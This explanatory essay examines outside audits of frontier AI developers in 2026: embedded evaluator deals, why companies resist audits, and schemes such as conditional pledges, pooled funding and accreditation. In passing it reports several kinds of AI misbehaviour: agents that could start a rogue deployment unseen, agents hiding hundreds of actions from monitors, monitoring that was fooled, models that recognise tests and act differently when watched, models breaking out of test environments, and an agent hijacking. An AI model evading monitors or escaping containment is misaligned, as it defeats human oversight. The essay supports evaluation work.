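Anthropic announced its METR arrangement 33 days after its pledge, and the terms are close to what Amodei described. The main reservations are that Anthropic chose the evaluator and that outsiders can't judge how narrow the redactions are until the evaluators' reports come out.

OpenAI took 65 days to sign its agreements, and most critics think they fall well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Both comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story carried by Boise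 State Public Radio.

Apollo's assessors can't talk to OpenAI staff as freely as an employee could. OpenAI approves in advance which staff they can speak to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before the discussion becomes substantive. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can say that OpenAI refused to confirm. An employee would have trouble warning an assessor discreetly under these rules. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property.

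OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The company acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

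OpenAI listed source code and training data among the resources it would share according to need, whereas Anthropic's embedded team can't normally see model architecture. For someone studying one training run, the code may be more useful than talking with staff. But thezvi points out that none of the four assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. To check that, an auditor would need internal messages and free conversation with staff, both of which Altman's phrase had seemed to offer.

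OpenAI had also agreed to outside evaluations that had not yet started. Apollo's four months of work had no known start date when the agreement was announced, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. METR's second assignment, a further test of OpenAI's monitoring, still depended on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

### Google, Meta and xAI

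Google, Meta and xAI promised an outside auditor or evaluator when they signed the Accord. Google and Meta already had some experience with outside evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that included both companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, but not xAI.

It is unclear how much further any of the three had gone by December. None of them had made Altman's promise, and the Accord set no deadline for them to name an evaluator. A lack of announcements would be weak evidence that nothing was happening, because this sort of work can go on for months before anyone publishes, as METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic did.

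### Cascade or shared pressure

One company acted first, its closest rival followed within hours, and four more signed a weaker promise 17 days later. The sequence would look much the same whether it was a cascade, with each company influenced by those before it, or the companies were all reacting to the same attack and the same government.

Altman's pledge is the best evidence that one company was following another. OpenAI had not publicly made this promise in the roughly two months since the Hugging Face attack, but Altman made it soon after Amodei did, and in Amodei's terms. A firm with an adoption threshold of one, meaning that it adopts a practice once one other firm has, would behave like this. So would a firm that wanted the credit without the burden, since the promise requires little of the company until evaluators arrive.

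OpenAI's later conduct fits shared pressure better than it fits copying Anthropic. When OpenAI announced its four agreements, it said they supported its commitments under the Accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. ITPro read too much into the reference to the Accord when it called it an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but the depth of access also suggests such pressure. If OpenAI had been copying Anthropic, its terms should have resembled Anthropic's, but they are closer to the Accord's call for an outside assessment of whether safety controls work.

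The Accord is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Six executives signed it on the same day at the president's invitation, and they would probably have done so whether or not they cared about one another's audits.

Some of the widening began before the attack. METR spent three weeks early in the year testing Anthropic's internal monitoring and published the results in March, then published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, according to METR's list of its own work. Anthropic had already proposed a law that would make large developers hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, The Decoder reported. Staff opinion may have mattered too. By late July, about one in ten Anthropic employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, compared with one in 30 at OpenAI and one in 50 at Google, by a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, and Anthropic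 later acted before OpenAI did.

The explanations can also work together, because a shock that frightens every company may lower all their thresholds at once. Suppose six firms had thresholds of 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 before July, so that none would go first. If the attack lowered each threshold by one, the first firm would act alone, the second would follow, and the other four would still be waiting for at least three firms to act. This matches the pledges of 12 September fairly well, though numbers that match are easy to choose after the event. It also shows why OpenAI's delivery matters to its competitors. Two companies have promised embedded evaluators, but a rival that counts only those providing employee-like access would count one.

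Internal records would be the most direct evidence. If OpenAI was already discussing embedded evaluators with METR or Apollo in August, Amodei's essay probably affected the timing and wording of its pledge more than the decision to make it. Lawyers in the California case might obtain these records, but the public can't count on seeing them.

Which companies open up next will also help show whether they are responding to their own incidents or to their closest competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed by September that their models had reached beyond test environments, and Google and xAI were not part of that run of disclosures. If companies are responding to their own incidents, Meta should open up sooner than Google. If they are responding to their closest competitors, Google has more reason than Meta to match Anthropic and OpenAI, and should do so even without an embarrassing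 incident of its own. Mistral and the Chinese developers can also see what Anthropic has done, but they did not sign the Accord and have less to fear from the US government. If one of them brought in an embedded evaluator, it would be hard to attribute that to American political pressure, although its own government might have asked for it.

The next assessments should also help show why outside evaluation widened. OpenAI and Transluce plan to start a second assessment in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. If political attention has moved elsewhere by then and the assessment goes ahead on those terms, pressure from Washington will seem a less complete explanation. If OpenAI postpones or narrows it, and Anthropic's next agreement with METR is also weaker than the first, then the companies were probably responding more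 to the summer's events than to each other.

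## What companies, auditors and experts say holds audits back

The events of 2026 fit several explanations of why companies opened up when they did. The people involved have also given their reasons for holding back, in surveys, interviews and public statements.

### Support in principle

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, meaning companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence and others doing similar research (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at such companies. Fifty of the 51 somewhat or strongly agreed that these companies "should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", including at least 24 of the 25 company respondents. Yet by mid-2026, only four of nine leading developers named the outsiders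 who had tested their flagship model, and none had let outsiders review the company's own safety tests.

The wording of the survey question explains part of the gap. It didn't specify access, cost, publication or a date, so a respondent could agree while picturing a light audit some years away. Schuett and colleagues think the abstract wording raised agreement, and on average 85% of respondents supported each statement on their list. Audits of how a company governs itself, which are more intrusive, scored 1.3 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.8 for audits of models. The survey also didn't cover whether respondents had any say in hiring an auditor.

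For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) surveyed 152 people in AI auditing, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit of an AI system, and interviewed leading practitioners. The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of audits as their two biggest barriers. Of the 43 who described their unmet needs, 28 said clients would not commit to fixing problems within a set time. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the client never made.

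Of all respondents, 95% wanted the law to require audits, at least for high-stakes systems. Auditors would gain business from such a law, but nearly two-thirds of the respondents weren't auditors. The survey predates ChatGPT, and the auditors it surveyed mostly examined systems such as hiring software, so it is better evidence of how companies in general treat auditors than of how frontier developers do.

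*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, concluded that demand for AI assurance was low partly because firms didn't understand the risks, the rules or what assurance could do for them. DSIT uses "AI assurance" for all the ways of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, including audits. The report draws on a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 30 interviews, and focus groups with 35 members of the public. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments, but only 35% had heard of red-teaming. In the focus groups, people preferred shortcuts, such as a familiar brand or a quality mark, to detailed explanations.

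Defence buyers have strong reasons to worry about errors, but Imperial College London found that confusion about what assurance firms offer, barriers to sharing information and slow procurement held back demand for their services in British defence and security.

Frontier developers can't plausibly claim the same ignorance, since they employ some of the people who invented the tests. But their customers' ignorance still reduces their incentive to get audited, because buyers who don't know what an audit is won't pay extra for an audited model.

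### Secrets, lawsuits and delay

Developers' most prominent objection to deep access in 2026 was that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the companies discussed having their own staff watch embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Outside evaluators do have security problems. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, but METR counted the attempt as a near-miss and spent more on security afterwards. Reuters' sources worried about a different danger, that evaluators might pass on what they learned, but did not describe this as something that had happened.

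Ordinary precautions can reduce both risks. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in summer 2026, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Companies can also use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment where an auditor can run agreed analyses without taking the data away. Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), calls this a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing".

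These precautions don't settle what an evaluator may publish, though, since the evidence of a risk may itself be a trade secret.

A less public objection is that audits create legal risk. Several people told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers would rather not know about a fault than have a written record of it. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute said that lawyers blocked even internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". Participants at a workshop held alongside the 2023 expert survey also worried that plaintiffs could use a disclosed risk as evidence in court.

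These are mostly outsiders' accounts of what lawyers think, but the reasoning is sound, if incomplete. A company that knew of a danger and did nothing may look worse in court than one that never checked for it. But an audit could also help a company that fixes what the auditor finds, by showing that it took reasonable care. Legal fear should therefore deter companies most when they expect to leave some findings unfixed, and the auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' study reported that clients often left findings unfixed. Auditors also fear legal action, and some proposals would protect those who test in good faith.

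The best evidence that developers care about delay is how little time they give evaluators. NPR reported that SecureBio had four business days with an OpenAI model, one fewer than agreed, and reduced the scope of its assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies "have all the bargaining power". According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), one reason firms withhold information from auditors is that they prioritise commercial delivery. The roadmap also cites the length of cybersecurity product certification, which took six months to a year on average, as a significant barrier to demand.

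### Missing standards

In the 2022 survey, just 7% of auditors said they used a standardised framework and set of tools. An internal auditor at a social media company told the researchers there were "literally no standards". Evaluators of frontier models told NPR much the same four years later, although by then the AEF-1 standard covered the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest.

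Without a standard, a company can't know what the auditor will ask for or what would count as a good result. The UK government notes that firms unsure what an auditor needs may fear sharing too much and weakening their security. Its remedy is to map the information that different kinds of assurance require, which is much easier than agreeing on what makes a model safe.

Auditors were less eager for formal standards than this complaint suggests. Respondents to the 2022 survey ranked accreditation of auditors among the least important of 13 possible regulations, and they split almost evenly on whether the law should define an audit. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, feared that a legal definition would be too narrow. Liz O'Sullivan, who then ran another, feared that a law requiring "audits" without defining them would attract dishonest firms. The lack of standards probably makes audits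 less useful and harder to plan, but it doesn't explain why a company would refuse a pilot whose terms it could negotiate.

### Too little access or too few auditors

In 2024, an Anthropic employee argued that the field urgently needed respected outside organisations that could competently judge companies' safety claims. METR acknowledged that it was short of capacity and couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it thought companies' reluctance to give access and share information was the bigger obstacle. It said some kinds of scrutiny need few staff, such as commenting on a company's test plans, working through a checklist or placing one observer inside the company. If a company did its part and METR lacked the staff, METR said it would want the public to know that METR was at fault.

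By 2026 METR's emphasis had shifted to hiring. Business Standard reported that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation could raise money but couldn't find enough people, even with advertised salaries of up to $503,000. If all of its roughly 35 employees earned that much, which is unlikely, wages would total about $18 million a year, and METR's recent funding commitments would cover them for four years.

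| | METR | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| New funding | About $71 million in commitments over six months | $40 million from investors |
| Staff | About 35 | 25, up from 8 less than a year earlier |
| Source of income | Donors, plus free use of AI companies' models | Investors, and fees from the developers whose models it tests |
| Main work | Autonomous capabilities, risk assessment, monitoring | Performance on professional tasks in law, finance and software, with some safety testing |

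Inc. Russia reported the figures for Vals AI, a testing start-up founded in 2024, and also reported that the start-up's revenue had grown eightfold since 2025. The money is also new for METR. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR suggested that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

Both organisations remain tiny beside the companies they assess. METR's $71 million is about one fourteen-thousandth of the trillion-dollar valuation leading developers hope for. The ratio shows how easily developers can outbid evaluators for staff, though it is a poor guide to what they could spend on audits, because a valuation isn't a budget. Hashim (2026) notes in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science,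 and that access to unreleased technology may tempt outside experts even more than the pay.

Tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal of the evaluation company EquiStamp said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder cybersecurity test would require information about software flaws that nobody has yet made public. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he has to bid against governments. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem "as always, is money", because evaluators need a viable business model. This is compatible with Barnes's view, since METR's success with donors doesn't give other evaluators an income. Vals AI earns income from developers that want to find their models' weaknesses and customers that want to know which model works best. Auditors that check whether companies keep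 their safety promises don't have a comparable market yet.

Evaluators' competence also limits audits. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that some of the 2026 break-ins by Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI models happened during tests with the start-up Irregular, and that the developers blamed a "misconfiguration" involving it. Irregular replied that no model had broken out of a secure environment and that no problems remained unresolved. A developer might reasonably hesitate to let a small firm run a dangerous test.

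Whether limited access or a shortage of auditors holds back audits more depends on the company. Training more auditors will produce more audits only if developers offer access for more audits than existing auditors can staff. Access seems to be the bigger limit at OpenAI, where METR got a narrower assignment than it had proposed. Staffing may be the bigger limit at Anthropic, since one critic complained that METR's embedded team was too small.

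The shortages also make each other worse. DSIT found that limited access to AI models held back the supply of outside assurance, because firms couldn't develop suitable tools without that access. Auditors learn much of their job inside companies, so some of today's shortage probably comes from developers' earlier refusals to let them in. A developer that waits for enough experienced auditors may therefore wait a long time.

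### Whether the science is ready

Some people think it makes sense to wait before adopting audits because nobody yet knows how to evaluate frontier models well. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply outside the settings where researchers test a model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said the field doesn't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents.

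Models that recognise tests make this worse. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to assess models that believe someone is watching. In the earlier example of a strict auditor, a pass raised customers' confidence that a company was sound from 70% to 92%, because the auditor missed only 20% of unsound companies. Suppose each unsound company's fault lies in its model, and half of these faulty models recognise the test and behave well. The auditor would then miss 60% of unsound companies, and a pass would raise confidence only to about 79%. Customers who didn't know that some models recognise the test would trust a pass too much.

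An early audit could do harm as well as waste money. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum study, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it assessed mentioned, recommended or included problematic measures. The UK government decided in 2025 that certifying assurance methods would be premature because it could imply a consensus that didn't exist and make the methods harder to update. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits soon, also warn that demanding more than auditors can deliver encourages them to cut corners.

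The usual reply is that methods improve only when people use them, and some evidence supports this. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested an Anthropic model without telling the company much about its approach, to stay impartial. Anthropic concluded that sharing more beforehand would have helped the testers find worrying behaviour, according to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023). By 2025 METR was asking OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

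In 2026, METR had access to the strongest internal models at four developers, which let it study a question that can't be answered by testing public models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, the two outside researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers hadn't checked the fixes.

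Doing more audits doesn't guarantee that auditors get better at them, however. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors to share their methods, only four linked to any results, and several cited confidentiality agreements. A field can do hundreds of private audits and learn little from them. The reply therefore supports early audits whose methods and mistakes other evaluators can study, but is a much weaker argument for confidential ones.

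The case for waiting is also weaker for some checks than for others. An auditor can find out whether managers followed the release procedure or whether monitoring covered every training run without predicting a model's behaviour. Where the weak science does matter, it also weakens the developers' own tests, which they rely on when releasing models. Mallen himself thinks evaluations have produced strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that researchers are starting to make progress on the problem of models recognising tests.

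Immature science is thus a good reason not to issue safety certificates or make customers rely on them, but it is a weak reason to refuse a limited audit in which the auditors state how uncertain their findings are. A developer that sincerely objects on these grounds could say which scientific advance would change its mind.

### Why stated reasons may not be the real ones

Companies can admit to protecting trade secrets more comfortably than to fearing embarrassment. The two motives should lead to different contracts, since a company worried about secrets needs to remove technical details but not to control the conclusions. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But according to Reuters' sources, both companies were still privately seeking strict control as late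 as 5 October, which went further than protecting secrets requires. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions.

Secrecy also doesn't easily explain OpenAI's November agreements on its own, because the company was more willing to share source code than to let Apollo's assessors talk freely with staff. Code is probably worth more to a competitor than most conversations, but a frank employee is more likely than code to reveal a broken promise.

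People within large companies also disagree about audits. A chief executive may want credit for openness, while the lawyers fear creating a written record and the product team fears missing a launch. The reason given for not having an audit therefore depends on who answers, and the researchers who fill in expert surveys may be the employees least worried about these risks.

Evaluators also have interests that could shape their explanations. An auditor short of clients has reason to blame unwilling companies, while one that is recruiting might stress the shortage of talent. Some also hold back criticism. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that, when writing and editing their report on the Hugging Face attack, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. They stood by their findings, but evaluators may describe companies' resistance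 more mildly in public than in private.

Participants at the 2023 workshop, who may have spoken more freely because its rules kept them anonymous, suggested that developers might give up profit for safety only if their rivals did too. They also mentioned the fear that a less responsible company would develop the technology first. Neither reason is specific to audits, but both match the models in which each firm waits for the others.

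Removing an obstacle and seeing what a company does is a better way to learn why it refuses an audit than asking it. If a developer still refuses after an auditor has offered to work on its premises, on its computers and under its security rules, leaks were probably not its main concern. If it accepts once a court or legislature limits the use of audit findings in lawsuits, it was probably worried mainly about being sued.

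## Ways to get the first audits done: pilots, pledges and shared funding

A company that fears leaks, delay or embarrassment can start with an outside check too small to do much harm. According to Bowman and colleagues, Anthropic described its 2025 sabotage report, which METR reviewed, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy. Other approaches change who goes first, who pays the auditor, or what can happen to a tester who finds something unwelcome.

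### Pilots with one company at a time

METR's review of the sabotage report took about ten weeks. METR and Anthropic staff shared a chat channel, and Anthropic could check the review for confidential information before publication but made no changes. METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to its checklist, to see whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview when it published the review.

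Even so, METR found an error. Training can push a model to make its written reasoning look harmless, which makes that reasoning less useful for spotting bad intentions. Anthropic first said that its training had applied negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6.

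OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of pilot in June and early July 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Skilled testers are scarce, but the two companies already employ many of them. They also had to share few secrets. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that both companies used the ordinary developer interface, with some safety filters relaxed, and that Anthropic couldn't use tests that required a model's private reasoning. They exchanged results before publishing to avoid major misunderstandings.

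When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users who asked about bombs, drugs or terrorist attacks, usually after a simple, direct request. It also found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind. Neither company had to go first, and each had reason to be fair because the other was about to publish too. But that mutual exposure could also lead two rivals to agree to go easy on each other. The exercise did not examine how either company makes decisions, so it did not amount to an audit of either one.

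Government institutes offer national security expertise that few private evaluators have. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. Its team found two new flaws that seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

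The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it models without some of their guardrails, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with fixes and retraining. This account comes from OpenAI, which had reason to present the work favorably. Still, a company gains from such fixes even if customers never hear of them and rivals don't follow, so it has less reason to wait.

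Pilots of this kind have been better at getting companies to return than at attracting new ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models that METR evaluated between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12 of them, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR wrote the other three, on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement.

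### Four companies at once

In late 2025, METR planned to assess each developer as a whole and combine the results into one public report on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part, and METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. The process had five steps:

1. METR negotiated an agreement with each company.
2. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored AI and how fast its models were improving.
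3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish, and could ask METR to remove its name from a particular fact.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies could withhold evidence, but they had no right to approve the public report or its conclusions. METR called this a meaningful improvement because earlier agreements had required it to submit some reports for approval. The finished report was more than 300 pages long, according to METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026).

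METR grouped its evidence by whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It thought a small one was plausible but concluded that the agents could not have kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR said its broad access let it state this conclusion without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

Being audited together reduces the disadvantage of going first. An awkward finding about four companies reflects on the industry rather than singling out one company. All four gave up staff time in the same month, so none gained a lead over the others. METR didn't tie the work to a product release, so no company had to postpone a launch. In the earlier example of six firms, a firm would lose 10 if audited alone but gain 2 if audited with three others.

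Google and Meta joined this exercise, although neither appears among the partners in METR's list of model evaluations. This suggests the joint format helped, but by 2026 METR was also better known and the companies had more reason to worry about their agents.

The protections for participants had drawbacks. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a careful developer couldn't use the report to win customers from a careless one. Any company could also leave without public notice until it had approved non-public information for the report, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began the process and withdrew. METR disclosed removed evidence only when it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted that it objected to relatively few removals, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

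### Going first to set a norm

A developer can also commit unconditionally and hope that its rivals follow, since they no longer have to wonder whether anyone will go first. Published safety policies spread partly this way. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first companies published theirs before 16 companies promised to do so in the Seoul commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, 12 companies had published one, so at least eight of the 20 that promised had not.

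Amodei's pledge of September 2026 to admit outside evaluators was the same kind of commitment. Such a step helps other companies more if they can see how it worked and copy it easily. METR published the checklist it gave Anthropic in 2025, though not the company's answers, so another developer can read the questions before deciding whether to invite METR.

The first company still risks being the only one. It may also abandon its commitment later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause development, and rivals have less reason to join if they expect this.

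### Pledges that take effect once enough rivals sign

A conditional pledge removes a company's risk of being the only one audited. Each company promises to have an audit if a set number of companies make the same promise by a deadline. If too few sign, no company is bound by its promise. Crowdfunding works the same way, since backers usually pay only if a project reaches its target.

Suppose again that an audit costs a firm 10 and earns it 4 for every other firm that is also audited. Six firms consider a pledge that takes effect once four have signed. The table assumes that firms that sign keep their word and the others stay unaudited.

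| Other firms that have signed | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing: assurance game | Payoff from not signing: prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

In the assurance game, a firm never loses by signing the pledge, whatever it expects the others to do. Without the pledge, a firm would get an audit only if it believed that each rival was more likely than not to have one.

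In the prisoner's dilemma, where unaudited firms share the benefit, the pledge works less well. Four firms might sign and gain 2 each, but the two that stayed out would gain 16 each, so every firm would hold back, hoping that four others would sign. A trigger of six prevents this, because the pledge then fails if any firm stays out. Each firm gets 10 if it signs along with the other five, and nothing if it refuses. But one firm could then block the pledge by refusing to sign. A firm that signed would still gain 10 by skipping its audit, so each would have to put down a deposit of more than 10, which it would lose if it cheated.

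A workable pledge would have to specify the depth of the audit, the date and the companies that count towards the trigger. Otherwise, a company could satisfy it with a few days of testing. The companies' conditional offers to pause development lacked such terms.

Competitors who make agreements also have to consider antitrust law. American courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal in themselves, but usually weigh the benefits of an agreement on standards against the harm to competition. A pledge to have an audit looks more like an agreement on standards. It would become riskier if it also set a minimum delay before each release, capped auditors' fees, or told signatories not to deal with unaudited companies. An independent body could hold and count the signed pledges so that the companies wouldn't need to discuss their release plans with one another.

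### Refusing fees and pooling them

When an evaluator takes no money from developers, a first audit costs the developer less and outsiders have one less reason to doubt the result. METR takes no fees from companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

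AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, some of it from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage presented these donors as insiders who want more accountability. They may be, but employees who own shares in a developer also gain if its audit goes well. This conflict of interest matters less for AVERI than it would for METR, because AVERI doesn't plan to audit companies regularly.

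Even under its stricter rule, METR has other ties to AI companies. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. Donors may also lose interest, and they are unlikely to pay for regular audits of every developer.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company put perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. For a leading company in 2025, that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. They think this structure would also ease antitrust concerns. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

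At roughly $1 million per AAL-2 audit, even the smallest of those contributions could pay for about ten. The fund would therefore probably run short of qualified auditors before it ran short of money. It would copy central payment from the successful experiment in Gujarat, but that experiment also used random assignment and repeat measurements. A company could refuse to contribute and still benefit from the trust that others had paid for, so the fund might need its own conditional pledge to get started. The fund also couldn't make a company open its records.

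### Accrediting auditors

Accreditation could help an auditor that has no track record. An outside body would test the auditor's competence and withdraw its approval if the work was poor. In the earlier example, a pass from an unknown auditor, equally likely to be strict or lenient, left customers 82% confident that a company was sound. If accreditation made them 90% sure that the auditor was strict, a pass from even its first audit would leave them about 90% confident that the company was sound. This works only if the accrediting body can tell strict auditors from lenient ones.

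Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic qualification for auditors in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics learn the job. A separate body would inspect the auditors, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies.

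In February 2025, the US government's AI Safety Institute authorised Scale AI as the first outside evaluator to test models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that companies could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so they could keep poor results private. Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI later that year. After a change like that, an accrediting body would have to review the auditor's independence as well as its skill.

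Someone also has to write the standard. OpenAI announced in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* that it had helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical assessments. Developers know what is feasible, but they may prefer standards they already meet. Brundage and colleagues recommend that many of the oversight body's board members come from outside both the AI and the auditing industries. Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to show a track record in red-teaming before the fund could hire them, but this entry requirement would shut out some of the newcomers who most need a first client.

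### Protecting testers who act in good faith

Researchers who test a public model for dangerous behaviour may break its terms of use, and the company can close their accounts or sue them. A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects them if they follow certain rules. Many speakers at a 2024 workshop called for such protection, which is already common for people who look for flaws in ordinary software (Freedom to Tinker, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)*, 2024).

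Developers can publish permission to test their systems, set up a channel for reports, and promise not to retaliate against researchers, all without waiting for a law. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute a private version of this protection when it switched off the system that would have banned the institute's accounts. A general safe harbour would extend similar treatment to researchers with no contract. These researchers can't see a company's internal records, but they can discover that a safeguard an auditor approved doesn't work, which helps outsiders judge the auditor.

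Auditors under contract face a different danger, which is that a developer whose share price fell after a harsh finding might sue them. The cost could ruin a small non-profit, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore decline to examine the riskiest systems. But if the law protected auditors completely, a careless one would not be liable for missing an obvious fault, and the developer might also escape liability by pointing to its clean audit. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and would make sure that either the auditor or the developer remained liable.

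### Whether easy pilots fix a low standard

Critics of light pilot audits worry that a company will get credit for being audited and then have no reason to accept a more thorough audit. Other companies might copy the easy version, and auditors who wanted more access would lose clients to those who asked for less.

Some of the evidence supports them. OpenAI had worked with METR since 2023, yet OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the company's November agreements but saw them as a probable retreat from Altman's promise. Deep access doesn't guarantee an informative report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) left out most of its best evidence at Anthropic's request, and METR found some of the omitted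 material hard even to describe without revealing it.

The reply is that an evaluator needs easy pilots to earn harder ones, and METR's history with Anthropic supports this. In 2025, METR got one staff interview and had to submit its review to the company. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled its monitoring of AI agents with modest effort. By October, METR had six people there and Anthropic had no veto over their conclusions. The early 2026 work and the Frontier Risk Report both came before the Hugging Face attack in July, so political pressure after it can't explain all of the progress.

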